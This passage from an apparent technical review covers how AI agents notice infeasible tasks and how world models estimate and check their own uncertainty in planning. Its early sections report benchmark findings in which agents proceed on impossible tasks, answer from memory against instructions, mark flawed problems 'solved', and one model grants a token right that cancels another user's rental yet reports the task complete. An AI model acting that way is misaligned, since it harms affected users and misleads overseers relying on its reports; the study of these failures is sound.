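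Missing tools were harder to detect. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) used a method called FeasiGen to build 1,036 tasks meant to be infeasible. They ran three strong models on solvable tasks, noted which tools every successful run had used, and removed those tools. Human annotators examined 283 of the resulting tasks and agreed that 268 were impossible with the remaining tools.

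Cheng and colleagues told each model to judge feasibility before doing anything and to reply with a stop signal if a tool was missing. GPT-5.5, the best of the nine models, still went ahead on 23.5 percent of the tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B, the worst, went ahead on 73.9 percent. Of the three Qwen models tested both with and without reasoning, two did better with it.

| Test | Model | Recognised without reasoning | Recognised with reasoning |
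|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable mazes | GPT-5.4 | 1 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Unreachable mazes | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Impossible problems in Bangla | Qwen3.5-27B | 64% | 90% |
| Missing tools | Qwen3.5-35B | 24% | 39% |
| Missing tools | Qwen3.5-122B | 28% | 42% |
| Missing tools | Qwen3.5-397B | 60% | 55% |

The largest Qwen model did slightly worse with reasoning because it tended to offer helpful suggestions, such as outside services the user could try, whereas without reasoning it replied that it had no suitable tool. Models may also have noticed the missing tool in some of the other failures. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 cases by hand and found that in 91 of them the model had written a final answer without calling any of the required tools. This broke the prompt's rule against answering from memory, but a model could do that even if it knew the tool was gone.

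Dividing the work between two models had a larger effect than reasoning. When one model planned and another executed, the pair went ahead with 2.6 to 19.6 percent of the infeasible tasks. A planner that must list the capabilities it needs before anyone calls a tool is more likely to notice that one is missing. But Cheng and colleagues tested the pairs only on infeasible tasks, so a pair that stopped on every task would have scored perfectly.

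Longer reasoning also can't make up for a false starting state. On one maze with an unreachable goal, Claude Opus 4.6 read a 9-by-9 grid as 11 by 11, put walls in the wrong places, and found a 14-step path that ran through real walls. Rodríguez Salgado found that the newer Opus 4.7 solved 90 of 100 mazes when given correct text grids, compared with 31 when given pictures. GPT-5.5 made the opposite error on one of the hardest mazes, declaring the goal unreachable although a 41-step route existed. Failing to find a route proves that none exists only if the search was complete, and a language model's answer doesn't include proof that it was.

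### Models of late 2026

The best models of late 2026 detect nearly all contradictions and impossible goals. They have also become much better at noticing when a fact or decision is missing, though there is less evidence for this, and many cheaper models still fail.

With its reasoning effort set to low, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 99.6 percent of the impossible Bangla problems and wrongly rejected 0.8 percent of the solvable ones. Every constraint is in the problem text, so a sufficiently thorough reader can get them all right.

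Checking the premises of an engineering problem takes more work, because the contradiction may appear only after a calculation. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote two versions of each of 30 problems, one valid and one made impossible by changing a single value or assumption. In one pair, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push but not pull. The mechanics imply that the beam's left end lifts by 3.49 millimetres, but the flawed version gives a gauge reading of 2.84 millimetres downward. Yang and Wang did not warn the models in the prompt that a problem might be flawed.

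GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 flawed problems. The older Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7, and Claude Sonnet 5 rejected only 3. Skill at solving problems doesn't fully explain the difference. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of a separate set of 25 valid problems and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the flawed ones.

Three other recent Claude models missed 12 flawed problems between them. In 11 of those replies, the model pointed out the flaw and answered a corrected problem, but still marked the original as "solved". A program that reads only the status field will miss the correction that an engineer would see in the reply, and will pass on the answer as a solution to the original problem.

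The wording of that field matters a lot. Yang and Wang replaced the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect. Opus 5 then rejected all 30 flawed problems, compared with 12 in a run with the old wording at about the same time, and Opus 4.8 went from 9 to 30. But Opus 4.8 also solved fewer of the valid versions, 19 instead of 24. The scores also vary between runs of the same prompt. In three earlier runs with the old prompt, Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems.

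In both of these tests, the model is given the whole problem. *NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have to look facts up. Its tasks involve non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which are records of ownership on a blockchain. A user might ask an agent to transfer a token to Bob but keep the 50 dollars' worth of digital currency in an account attached to it. If the account is unlocked, the agent should withdraw the money and then transfer the token. If it is locked, the money would go to Bob along with the token, so the agent should stop. The instruction is the same in both cases, so the agent can only find out which one applies by making a query.

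The test contains 45 such pairs, and the two cases in each pair differ in a single fact. GPT-6.1 Sol handled both cases correctly in 42 pairs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 37, while the three weakest models each did so in at most 2. Agents could not have reached the higher scores by acting without looking first, as the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 models mostly did.

Some tasks depend on a choice that only the user can make, so the agent has to ask first. In the set built from NFT standards, GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 each got 8 of 10 such tasks right, compared with 96 and 93 percent of the impossible tasks. Ten of the fifteen models got 3 or fewer. The average across all fifteen was 75 percent on impossible tasks and 32 percent on those with a missing choice. Scores on the Agent Planning Benchmark were almost the same, at 72 percent for contradictions and 33 percent for missing information. The match may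 be partly a coincidence, because the tasks differ and many of the fifteen models are small or cheap. Still, the results suggest that the improvement on missing information is concentrated in the strongest models.

In one failure, Claude Haiku 5.5 was asked to give Bob the right to use a token. It checked who owned the token but not whether someone was already renting it. It then granted Bob the right, which cancelled another user's rights, and reported that the task was complete.

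## Measuring how far to trust each simulated step

A learned world model returns a next state for any state and action, including combinations that never occur in its training data. It has no list of preconditions for a validator to check, and a prediction based on thousands of similar cases looks no different from one based on none. A planner therefore also needs a score for each step that tends to be high when the prediction is wrong.

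### Comparing several models

Ensemble disagreement is a long-established way to measure how far to trust a simulated step. A developer trains several networks, each with different random initial weights and its own random resample of the same data. At every simulated step, the planner gives all the networks the same state and action and measures how much their predictions differ.

The networks' predictions are close together where training data are plentiful, because every network has to fit the same examples. When data are scarce, many different answers fit equally well, and networks that started differently tend to extrapolate differently. Suppose five networks predict how long the van will take over the bridge. For an ordinary weekday they predict 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 minutes, a standard deviation of 0.6. For a snowy day, which is rare in the delivery records, they predict 22, 26, 30,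 38 and 44. The standard deviation is now 8 minutes, so the average of 32 is much less trustworthy.

A single network can also predict a variance along with its mean, but that variance mostly reflects how much outcomes varied by chance in training. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) excludes this chance variation by measuring only the variance across five predicted means. The means come from five predictors that share most of their network and differ in the final layers. The paper also describes an alternative that uses one network, switches off a random selection of its units in each of 10 passes, and measures the spread of the results.

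### Subtracting a penalty

A common way to keep an optimiser from exploiting a model's errors is to lower the predicted reward wherever the prediction is uncertain. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the rule as

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where r is the predicted reward, u measures the model's uncertainty, and the designer chooses the weight λ.

Suppose one plan has a predicted value of 10 and a disagreement of 3, and a safer plan has a predicted value of 8 and a disagreement of 0.5. With a disagreement weight of λ = 1, the first scores 10 − 3 = 7 and the second 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, so the planner picks the safer plan. The two tie at λ = 0.8, and with any lower weight the planner picks the first. The first plan may really be worth 10, and at λ = 1 the planner gives up that possibility in exchange for predictions with more data behind them.

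Researchers reached this rule in stages. *Reading Uncertainty from Frozen World Models for Visual Planning* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an early method, PILCO (2011). PILCO learned a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of likely outcomes with each prediction. It carried that range forward from step to step and minimised the expected cost.

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, used an ensemble of neural networks instead. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) explains how their method, PETS, evaluates a sequence of actions. For the first action, PETS draws many possible next states from the networks' predictions. It then applies the second action to each state, draws again, and repeats this until the sequence ends. On a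 simulated running robot, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than one leading method that learns without a world model, and 125 times fewer than another. But PETS ranks plans by average reward, so it ranks a plan that averages 10 above one that averages 8, however widely the outcomes vary.

MBPO (2019) limited how far the simulation could run. According to Zidan and colleagues, it used an ensemble to set a trust horizon and trained the agent only on rollouts that stopped before predictions became unreliable. *MOPO* (2020) introduced the penalty, in a method for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings and so can't discover a mistake by trying something out. Its main theorem is that the agent will do roughly as well as any policy that keeps to situations where u is small.

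The theorem requires u to bound the model's true error, but in practice u is a heuristic. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original work tried only one heuristic, the largest chance variance that any network in the ensemble predicted. Later researchers instead tried measures of disagreement among the networks.

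According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), *MOReL* (2020) treats a state and action as unknown if any two models' predicted next states are further apart than a set threshold. The simulation then jumps to a halt state with a large negative reward, so the plan gets no credit for anything it would have achieved afterwards.

Both ideas are still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the penalty to train controllers for real robots. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (2026), Liu, Peng and colleagues use disagreement to discard unreliable rollouts and to reward the agent for exploring where its model is weak.

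### Warning signs inside one model

Training several copies of a large world model takes a lot of compute, so a warning that needs only one model would be useful. Hansen and Wang (2026) tested this approach in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, using a 350-million-parameter model. Their dataset contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, including walking, moving objects on a table and playing arcade games, with the action and reward recorded at every step. They trained the model on 200 tasks and held out the other 10 for testing.

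The model works in three stages. After the usual encoder and dynamics model comes a decoder, which turns the predicted latent state back into an image. The dynamics model begins with random noise and refines it into a prediction over several small steps. Hansen and Wang use *hallucination* for output that looks plausible but departs from what the environment would do, and they found a different kind at each stage:

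- *Perceptual hallucination* happens before any simulation. Given an unfamiliar maze, the encoder and decoder might reproduce the agent and goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from the training data. The planner then starts from a false state.
- In *action-marginalized hallucination*, the prediction barely depends on the action. Hansen and Wang detect it by shuffling the actions among examples. If the prediction error grows by less than 10 percent, the model is ignoring them.
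- In *scene-diverging hallucination*, something physically impossible happens during a rollout. In the game Pong, for instance, the ball may jump back into play after a point.

They then defined three signals, none of which needs labelled errors or further training. The first is the *round-trip residual*,

uᵣ = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

where ẑ is the predicted latent state. The program renders ẑ as an image, encodes the image again, and measures how far the result is from ẑ. An image unlike anything in training tends not to survive the trip. *Flow instability* measures how much the predicted end result still moves during the second half of the refinement steps. For *inter-seed variance*, the program repeats the prediction from different random noise, with the same past and action, and measures the spread.

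All three signals also rise when a lot is moving on screen, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the typical amount of motion. They compared the adjusted signals with rollout quality on 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames from the training tasks. Higher values of every signal went with worse rollouts, with a rank correlation of about 0.80 in magnitude.

They also tested how well each signal identifies the tasks in which the model ignores actions or the scene diverges. The table gives each signal's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one (0.5 is equivalent to guessing).

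| Signal | Ignored actions | Diverging scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |

The last row is a reason for caution, because the amount of motion does nearly as well as the purpose-built signals for diverging scenes. This may be partly because Hansen and Wang score a rollout by how much it improves on repeating the last frame. When little moves, repetition is hard to beat, and the signals also rise because they are divided by the amount of motion. The correlation of 0.80 also pools sequences from 200 tasks, so some of it may come from separating hard tasks from easy ones, whereas a planner needs to tell good steps from bad ones within the same task.

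Hansen and Wang treat inter-seed variance as epistemic uncertainty, but it can also reflect randomness in the outcome being modeled, since even a perfect model of a coin toss would give different results from different noise.

They argue that all three kinds of hallucination come from gaps in the training data, and their attempts to fill the gaps support this. Sampling equally from every task, instead of from every frame, improved all three signals and the rollouts. For the 10 unseen tasks, they used the round-trip residual to choose which situations to explore and retrained the model on 50 recordings per task. The planner's average score rose from 0.276 to 0.325, on a scale from 0 to 1. Recordings of expert or human play raised it to 0.362, while recordings of random actions lowered it to 0.228. Each score is based on only three episodes per task.

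Hansen and Wang leave open whether the findings apply to models with billions of parameters, or to real robots with noisy sensors and a partial view of their surroundings. They also note the high cost of training such models and the need for more varied data.

### A slippery floor

Hansen and Wang measured the correlation on tasks whose physics the model had seen in training. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested what happens to ensemble disagreement when the physics changes.

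Khan and Šiljak used DINO-WM, a world model for robots that relies on a pretrained image encoder. The encoder is *frozen*, meaning its parameters stay fixed, and only the predictor of the next latent state learns from the robot's data. In the simulated task, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a table. They trained three predictors and a separate network that estimates the block's position from a latent state, so that they could compare predictions with the block's true position.

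On the normal floor, disagreement among the predictors was a fair guide to error one step ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.56, but the correlation was much weaker over longer rollouts. In the next test, the floor became slippery partway through a run while the predictors kept receiving real images. Prediction error rose to 2.79 times its normal level, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. An alarm set to go off in 5 percent of normal runs went off in 2 percent of the slippery ones. The largest rise in disagreement, 13 percent, came from a change in lighting that had no effect on how the block moved.

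To find the reason, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier images in the predictors' input with copies of the current one, removing all evidence of the block's motion. This changed the error by less than 3 percent, even when the block was sliding on the slippery floor. The predictors had not learned to use the block's motion. In training, friction was always the same and the block moved only when pushed, so the current image and the action were almost enough to predict what came next. KataGo's network had similarly failed to use its superko input.

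A more varied ensemble would probably not help, because every member would still fail to use the evidence that the floor is slippery. This failure produces the shared error b in the earlier formula, which cancels when predictions are compared. The predictors' inputs do contain the evidence, since a simple classifier given the same encoded images could often tell the slippery floor from the normal one (AUROC 0.77).

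The ensemble was small, its members trained for about 5 percent as many steps as the released DINO-WM model, and there was only one task. But the released model also ignored the block's motion, so short training doesn't explain that result. Khan and Šiljak don't claim that MOPO or MOReL fails in the same way, since those methods use short lists of physical measurements instead of encoded images.

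### Adding a readout to a frozen model

DINO-WM makes a single prediction for each action, with no indication of how reliable it is. Yin and colleagues recovered some information about reliability without changing the model. They ran it on recorded actions and trained a second network to predict, from the model's output, where points on an object had actually ended up. For each point, this readout network produces a heatmap of probabilities for every place in the image. Because the network learns from the model's mistakes, it produces a spread-out heatmap for the kinds of prediction that often go wrong.

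In one example, a simulated robot had two ways to grasp a block. The heatmaps put the probability of lifting the block at 99.7 percent for one grasp and 62.4 percent for the other. A readout that returned only the most likely position placed the block in nearly the same spot for both and ranked the riskier grasp first, and that grasp failed.

Over 102 episodes of block lifting, a planner that used full heatmaps succeeded 86.3 percent of the time, compared with 59.8 percent for one that used single positions. When the first planner used the same network but only the peak of each heatmap, it succeeded 73.5 percent of the time, so the 12.8-point drop comes from discarding the uncertainty.

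Yin and colleagues also carried out 5,117 candidate actions to check the heatmaps' probabilities. The robot lifted the block 3 percent of the time when the predicted chance was below 2 percent, and 91 percent of the time when it was 98 percent or more, so the highest predictions were somewhat too high.

In another control, using the T-shaped block, planning with DINO-WM reached 94.0 percent of goals with heatmaps and 89.3 percent with single positions. When an exact simulator replaced the world model, the success rates were 92.7 percent with heatmaps and 94.0 percent with single positions. The heatmaps therefore helped only when the predictions could be wrong, as expected if they measure the model's errors. All of these tests were in simulation.

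*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a checking network on real transitions. It adds noise to the true next latent state and trains the network to correct it back towards the original. The size of the network's correction to a DINO-WM prediction indicates how far that prediction lies from any state that could follow the current one. The corrections for separate image patches also show where the error is. The AUROC for detecting bad predictions was 0.80 in a simple environment with a wall and 0.69 in a maze.

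The network receives the current and predicted states but not the action, so it accepts a prediction that shows a state a different action could have produced. Alrasheed and colleagues tried adding a check that infers the action from the two states and compares it with the real one, but the check did no better than guessing. Even a perfect version would not catch that the van's bridge is closed, because a van that has crossed the river is a possible scene.

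A frozen model can support a sharper diagnosis when its predictions can be compared with a real observation. *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers robots whose commands are distorted, for instance rotated by a few degrees because a joint has slipped. The method computes what the model would have predicted under each possible distortion and selects the one that best fits what the camera recorded. The planner can then compensate. Success on the T-shaped block task rose from 65.0 to 86.2 percent, and on a real arm the reaching error fell from 36 millimetres to between 3 and 5. The method covers only the kinds of distortion its designers listed, and it needs real observations, so it can't rate a step that the robot has only simulated.

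### Training a model to report its own doubt

Other researchers build the uncertainty into the model during training. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, start from the problem that a predicted probability doesn't reveal how much experience supports it. Three sunny days out of five and 60 out of 100 both suggest a 60 percent chance of sun, but the second estimate is much better supported. Their model therefore predicts an amount of evidence, S, along with the probabilities, and calculates its doubt as

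u = W / (W + S)

where W is a constant. With W = 2, five observations give a doubt of 0.29 and a hundred give 0.02. DreamerV3, a widely used world model, in effect assumes the same evidence for every prediction, equivalent to S = 198, even for situations it has never encountered.

During training, one term pulls S towards zero, and S stays high only where the model fits observed transitions well. The evidence should therefore stay low for combinations of state and action that the agent has never tried. In one test, the doubt signal raised an alarm before each of 20 falls, while the spread of the predicted probabilities raised none. In a navigation test, an agent that took the doubt into account reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362. Wen and colleagues describe the navigation test as a controlled case study, so it is a poor guide to how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

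*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) does something similar for video. Its model outputs a confidence level for each patch of every image it generates. In a simulation of a robot reaching for a pot, the model generated a nonexistent green object inside the gripper, and the confidence map marked that area as highly uncertain.

### From a score to a margin of error

A disagreement of 3 or a doubt of 0.29 doesn't show how large the error is likely to be. *Conformal prediction* turns such scores, or plain prediction errors, into an error margin with a guaranteed success rate. It needs *calibration data*, a set of past cases in which both the prediction and the outcome are known.

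Suppose a model's predictions for nine earlier van trips were off by 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6 and 11 minutes, and the dispatcher wants a margin that holds at least 80 percent of the time. With n past errors and a target of 1 − α, the margin is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, in the sorted list. Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth error is 6 minutes. If the model predicts 20 minutes for the next trip, the dispatcher can expect it to take between 14 and 26 minutes.

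If the next trip is of the same kind as the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has at least an 8 in 10 chance of being no larger than the eighth. This holds however bad the model is, but a poor model gets a wide margin.

The guarantee holds only on average over all trips, though. If the bridge is closed one day in twenty, a 90 percent margin can fail on every closed day and still hold for 90 percent of trips overall.

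A planner can also break the guarantee by choosing actions unlike those in the calibration data. Suppose six of the nine trips were short, with errors of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 minutes, and the other three were long, with errors of 4, 6 and 11. If the planner mostly picks long trips, a 6-minute margin will fail more often than the guarantee allows, even though the van's model and the roads have not changed.

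Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured this effect on 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm, using a released version of DINO-WM. The model's errors were larger for larger movements. They drew the calibration data mostly from small movements and the test cases mostly from large ones, in three increasingly uneven mixes. A margin meant to hold in 90 percent of cases held in 81.6, 69.0 and 55.0 percent, respectively.

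The remedy is to give each calibration case a weight,

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

where P(x) is how common a state and action x is in the calibration data and Q(x) is how common it is once the planner is in charge. If the planner makes long trips four times as common relative to short ones, each long trip gets a weight of 4 and each short one a weight of 1. For a new long trip, the total weight is 6 + 12 + 4 = 22, including the new trip itself. The errors up to 6 minutes account for 14 of that, or 64 percent, and including the 11-minute error brings it to 82 percent. The margin grows from 6 minutes to 11.

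In practice, the weights are unknown, so Mittal and Gupta estimated them with a classifier trained to distinguish calibration cases from the planner's cases. The classifier needs only the states and actions, so it can run before any outcomes are known. With the estimated weights, coverage under the most uneven mix rose from 55.0 to 90.9 percent. But a few cases had most of the total weight, so the 500 calibration samples were only as informative as about 73 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights at 5 reduced this imbalance but lowered coverage to 83.8 percent.

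No planner chose the actions in this experiment, and a real one could stray much further from the calibration data. If it picks an action that never occurs there, there are no past errors to reweight. The guarantee also covers only one step at a time and assumes that the world still responds to each action as it did before. If the floor turns slippery or the city closes the bridge, the planner may still encounter the same states and choose the same actions, so every weight would stay at 1 and the margin would not widen.

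## Checking a whole imagined future

A rollout of 50 steps can be wrong even when every step in it looks trustworthy. Suppose each step independently has a 0.98 probability of being right. The probability that all 50 are right is then 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. For a 90 percent chance of getting all 50 right, the model would have to average no more than about one mistake per 475 steps.

### How errors grow

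Real errors are rarely independent. After a wrong step, the model predicts from a state that never occurred, which can make the next mistake more likely. The size of an error also matters, and it may shrink or grow as the rollout continues.

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) separates three cases. Suppose each step adds an error of at most e, and the model multiplies any error already present by at most L. After k steps the total error is at most

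e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

Suppose a van makes 50 stops, with a new error of up to 1 minute at each. If slack in the schedule halves every delay before the next stop (L = 0.5), the total error stays below 2 minutes. If delays carry over unchanged (L = 1), it can reach 50 minutes. If each delay grows by 10 percent before the next stop because a late van meets heavier traffic (L = 1.1), it can exceed 19 hours.

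*Dreamer-SAC* (2026) tested a driving model on 512 recorded sequences. The model's average error rose from 0.855 at the first step to 3.698 at the fifth, slightly less than if errors had simply added up. However, *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) finds that an error damages a plan only if it affects something the decision depends on. A rollout could get the van's colour wrong at every step and still lead to the right route. But each extra step gives a relevant error another chance to change the decision.

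### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

A planner that picks the best of many rollouts tends to pick one the model has overrated, even when the model's errors average zero. Suppose five routes all take 30 minutes, and the model predicts 24, 28, 30, 33 and 35. The errors cancel out, but the planner picks the route with the 24-minute prediction, and the trip takes 6 minutes longer than predicted. If a sixth route takes 27 minutes and the model predicts that exactly, the planner still picks the route with the 24-minute prediction, and the trip takes 3 minutes longer than the sixth route would have.

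Smith and Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, give its approximate size when N candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed. The chosen plan then looks better than it is by about

σ√(2 ln N)

where σ is the typical error. With σ = 4 minutes, that is about 15 minutes for 1,000 candidates and 17 for 10,000. An error common to all the candidates doesn't affect the choice, since it leaves their order the same. *SAFER* (2026), which applies the same reasoning to a driving planner, shows that the loss depends on the model's errors for just two candidates, the best one and the chosen one. A model can therefore be accurate on average and still choose badly.

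Jia and colleagues looked for this effect in planners that use DINO-WM and a similar world model. The planner samples sequences of actions, keeps those whose predicted outcome is closest to a goal image, samples more sequences like them, and repeats. For each failure, they scored a known solution with the planner's own measure. If it scored better than everything the planner had tried, the search was at fault; otherwise, the scoring was.

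On the T-shaped block task, 17 of 20 failures with DINO-WM came from the search. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, all 67 failures came from the scoring. There, the distance to the goal image separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when measured on real outcomes, but only 0.54, close to chance, when measured on predicted ones.

More computation helped only with the first kind of failure. A search four times larger raised DINO-WM's successes on the block task from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld it found plans with better predicted scores in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. (With the second world model they rose from 27 to 34, a difference small enough to be chance.)

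Different search methods may exploit a model's errors to a similar degree. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that follow the model's gradients with planners that sample. All of them overestimated their returns, by 2.05 to 2.19 with a 10-step horizon and by 2.41 to 2.56 with a 30-step horizon. Some of that overestimation came from the system's learned value estimates for final states rather than from selection.

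According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), practical systems keep rollouts short, replan often or penalise ensemble disagreement. The penalty can work only if disagreement rises when a rollout goes wrong.

### Rollouts that drift back to the familiar

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it does, using the recurrent state-space model, the design behind the Dreamer family of world models. While the agent is acting, each new image corrects the model's latent state. During a rollout there are no images, so the model relies entirely on its own predictions.

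The four control tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and making a simulated cheetah, hopper and walker move. For each task, Berger and colleagues trained the system five times, for a million steps each time. They also trained five separate networks to predict the next latent state, and used the disagreement among their predictions as the measure of uncertainty.

From each training run, Berger and colleagues chose the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement, which they treated as familiar, and the ten with the highest, which they treated as unfamiliar. From each state they ran ten rollouts of 50 steps, with the agent's policy choosing actions from the imagined states. An added decoder converted each latent state into the positions of the body's parts. They then ran the same actions in the real simulator and measured how far the imagined body was from the simulated one.

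The imagined body kept moving further from the real one, whether the start was familiar or unfamiliar. Disagreement stayed low throughout from familiar starts. From unfamiliar starts, it began high but soon fell to the same level as from familiar ones, while the real error kept growing. A planner that used disagreement to estimate error would have rated its predictions as more reliable as they got worse.

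Berger and colleagues attribute this to an *attractor*, a region of latent states that rollouts tend to move towards. The model has learned many transitions among common states, so an unusual starting state can lead to a common one after a few predictions, even if the real body does something else. The five networks were trained on plenty of data for common states, so they agree there. Each network predicts only what follows from the current latent state, and that prediction may be right even though the rollout should never have reached that state.

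The drift also inflated predicted rewards. In rollouts from 1,000 random starts per training run, they were consistently higher than the rewards the simulator gave for the same actions. The model's reward predictions were accurate when real images kept correcting the latent state. A likely reason is that the common states were mostly those of a competent agent, such as a cheetah in full stride, and these earn high rewards. The planner favors errors that raise predicted reward, which would then add to the model's existing bias.

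There is stronger evidence for the growing gap between error and disagreement than for its cause. Berger and colleagues identified the attractor from two-dimensional plots of latent states, and they call those findings observations, not definitive results. Disagreement was also likely to fall somewhat from the unfamiliar starts, because they had picked those starts for their high disagreement, and extreme values tend to be followed by less extreme ones. That can't explain why disagreement stayed flat from familiar starts as the error grew. A version of the model with discrete latent states showed the same pattern. By contrast, an ensemble that directly predicted joint positions and speeds became unstable from an unfamiliar start, and its disagreement stayed high.

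Hansen and Wang's warning signals, by comparison, had a correlation of about 0.80 in strength with the quality of rollouts over 24 frames. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Hansen and Wang | Berger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 24 frames | 50 steps |
| Starting points | held-out recordings of training tasks | the most and least familiar states |
| Actions | recorded in advance | chosen during the rollout |
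| Warning | three signals from one model | disagreement among five networks |
| Error | image quality | body position |
| Comparison | between sequences from 200 tasks | between early and late steps |

The last difference may matter most, because a signal can separate hard tasks from easy ones and still not rise when a particular rollout goes wrong.

A model with a different design failed in much the same way. Khan and Šiljak tested their DINO-WM ensemble on actions unlike those in its training data. By step 10, the error in the block's position was 2.6 times as large as with ordinary actions, but disagreement among the ensemble's members was only 1.2 times as large. By step 50, disagreement was lower than with ordinary actions.

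A warning that accumulates over the rollout may work better, since a return to familiar states can't cancel uncertainty from earlier steps. Wen and colleagues compute such a score, called trust, from their model's uncertainty at each step. In one game, lava appeared in the actual game from the second step but never in the rollout. By step 6, trust had fallen to 0.16, compared with a median of 0.42 for rollouts from calm scenes. Across ten training runs, dropping the least trusted fifth of imagined steps at each depth reduced the average error by 11.0 percent, a modest improvement over the 6.8 percent from using only the latest step's uncertainty.

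### When an obstacle fades from the rollout

A rollout can also lose a fact that should change the plan. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (Kwon, Delavari and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined this in a driving simulator. The world model was also a recurrent state-space model, trained on 96,000 frames of expert driving.

They trained a small network, or *probe*, to recognise from a latent state whether an obstacle was ahead. They then collected 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without, and applied the probe to both the latent state based on real images and the states the model imagined from it.

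| Latent state | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|
| Based on real images | 0.85 |
| 1 imagined step ahead | 0.79 |
| 5 steps | 0.77 |
| 10 steps | 0.74 |
| 15 steps | 0.71 |

The gap between the probe's average scores for scenes with an obstacle and clear scenes shrank by 57 percent over the 15 steps. Disagreement among the model's five prediction heads did not reveal the problem, because all five were losing the obstacle in the same way. Its AUROC for telling the two kinds of scene apart was 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15.

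The car avoided all 28 obstacles when it had exact obstacle coordinates from the simulator and a set of mechanisms for using them. Without these, it avoided none of the 9 obstacles on the route where Kwon and colleagues tested this. That failure can't be attributed to the fading of obstacle information alone, because they removed six mechanisms at once, including prepared steering manoeuvres, and some of the information was still present after 15 steps.

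The study covers one trained model and obstacles that don't move. The probe was trained only on states based on real images, so some of its decline may reflect the unfamiliar form of imagined states. But a fixed difference in form would have lowered its score only once, and the score kept falling. Training a second probe on imagined states would settle whether form contributed, but Kwon and colleagues had no obstacle labels for those states.

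### Finding and correcting impossible scenes

MEND, the checking network that Alrasheed and colleagues trained on real transitions, can show where an imagined scene has gone wrong. Errors become more concentrated as a rollout continues. The fifth of image patches that MEND scores as most suspicious contains about a third of the total error after one step and more than 80 percent deep into a rollout. In one maze, the imagined agent had wandered by step 17 into an area the real agent never visited, and MEND still identified which patches were wrong.

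The same network can push a faulty prediction back towards a possible state. One correction reduced the error by 6.4 percent in the environment with a wall and 3.0 percent in the maze, and almost every prediction improved at least slightly. The benefit of a single correction vanished during a rollout, so Alrasheed and colleagues repeated the correction at every step. Even then, the reduction in the wall environment shrank from 8.2 percent at step 1 to 3.5 percent at step 9.

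MEND can't correct an error that leads to another possible scene, such as an agent in the wrong corridor or a cheetah running when the real one has stumbled. If each step follows plausibly from the one before, a rollout can end up far from the truth without containing anything impossible. The drift that Berger and colleagues describe would produce this kind of future.

### Checking the decision instead of the picture

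A planner doesn't need a perfect rollout if it can tell that its preferred action is better than the others. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, test for this directly. Their method, CURE, calculates a margin for the planner's choice over each alternative:

margin = predicted advantage − model error × support gap

The first term comes from the rollouts, and the model error comes from recorded clips kept out of training. The support gap measures how much the training data's coverage differs between the two choices, and it grows when either choice is rare in that data.

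For example, suppose the model predicts that the bridge will save 15 minutes and its typical error is 4 minutes. With a support gap of 2, the margin is 15 − 8 = 7 minutes, and the choice passes. With a gap of 5, the margin is 15 − 20 = −5, and the predicted saving is too poorly supported to trust. (CURE allows a small negative margin, which the user sets.)

Kim and colleagues measured decisions by their regret, on a scale where the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average. In a simulated task of pushing blocks across a table, the 22 percent of decisions that passed the check had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Picture quality was a poor guide to which decisions were good. The 22 percent with the sharpest videos, by a standard measure, had a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the others.

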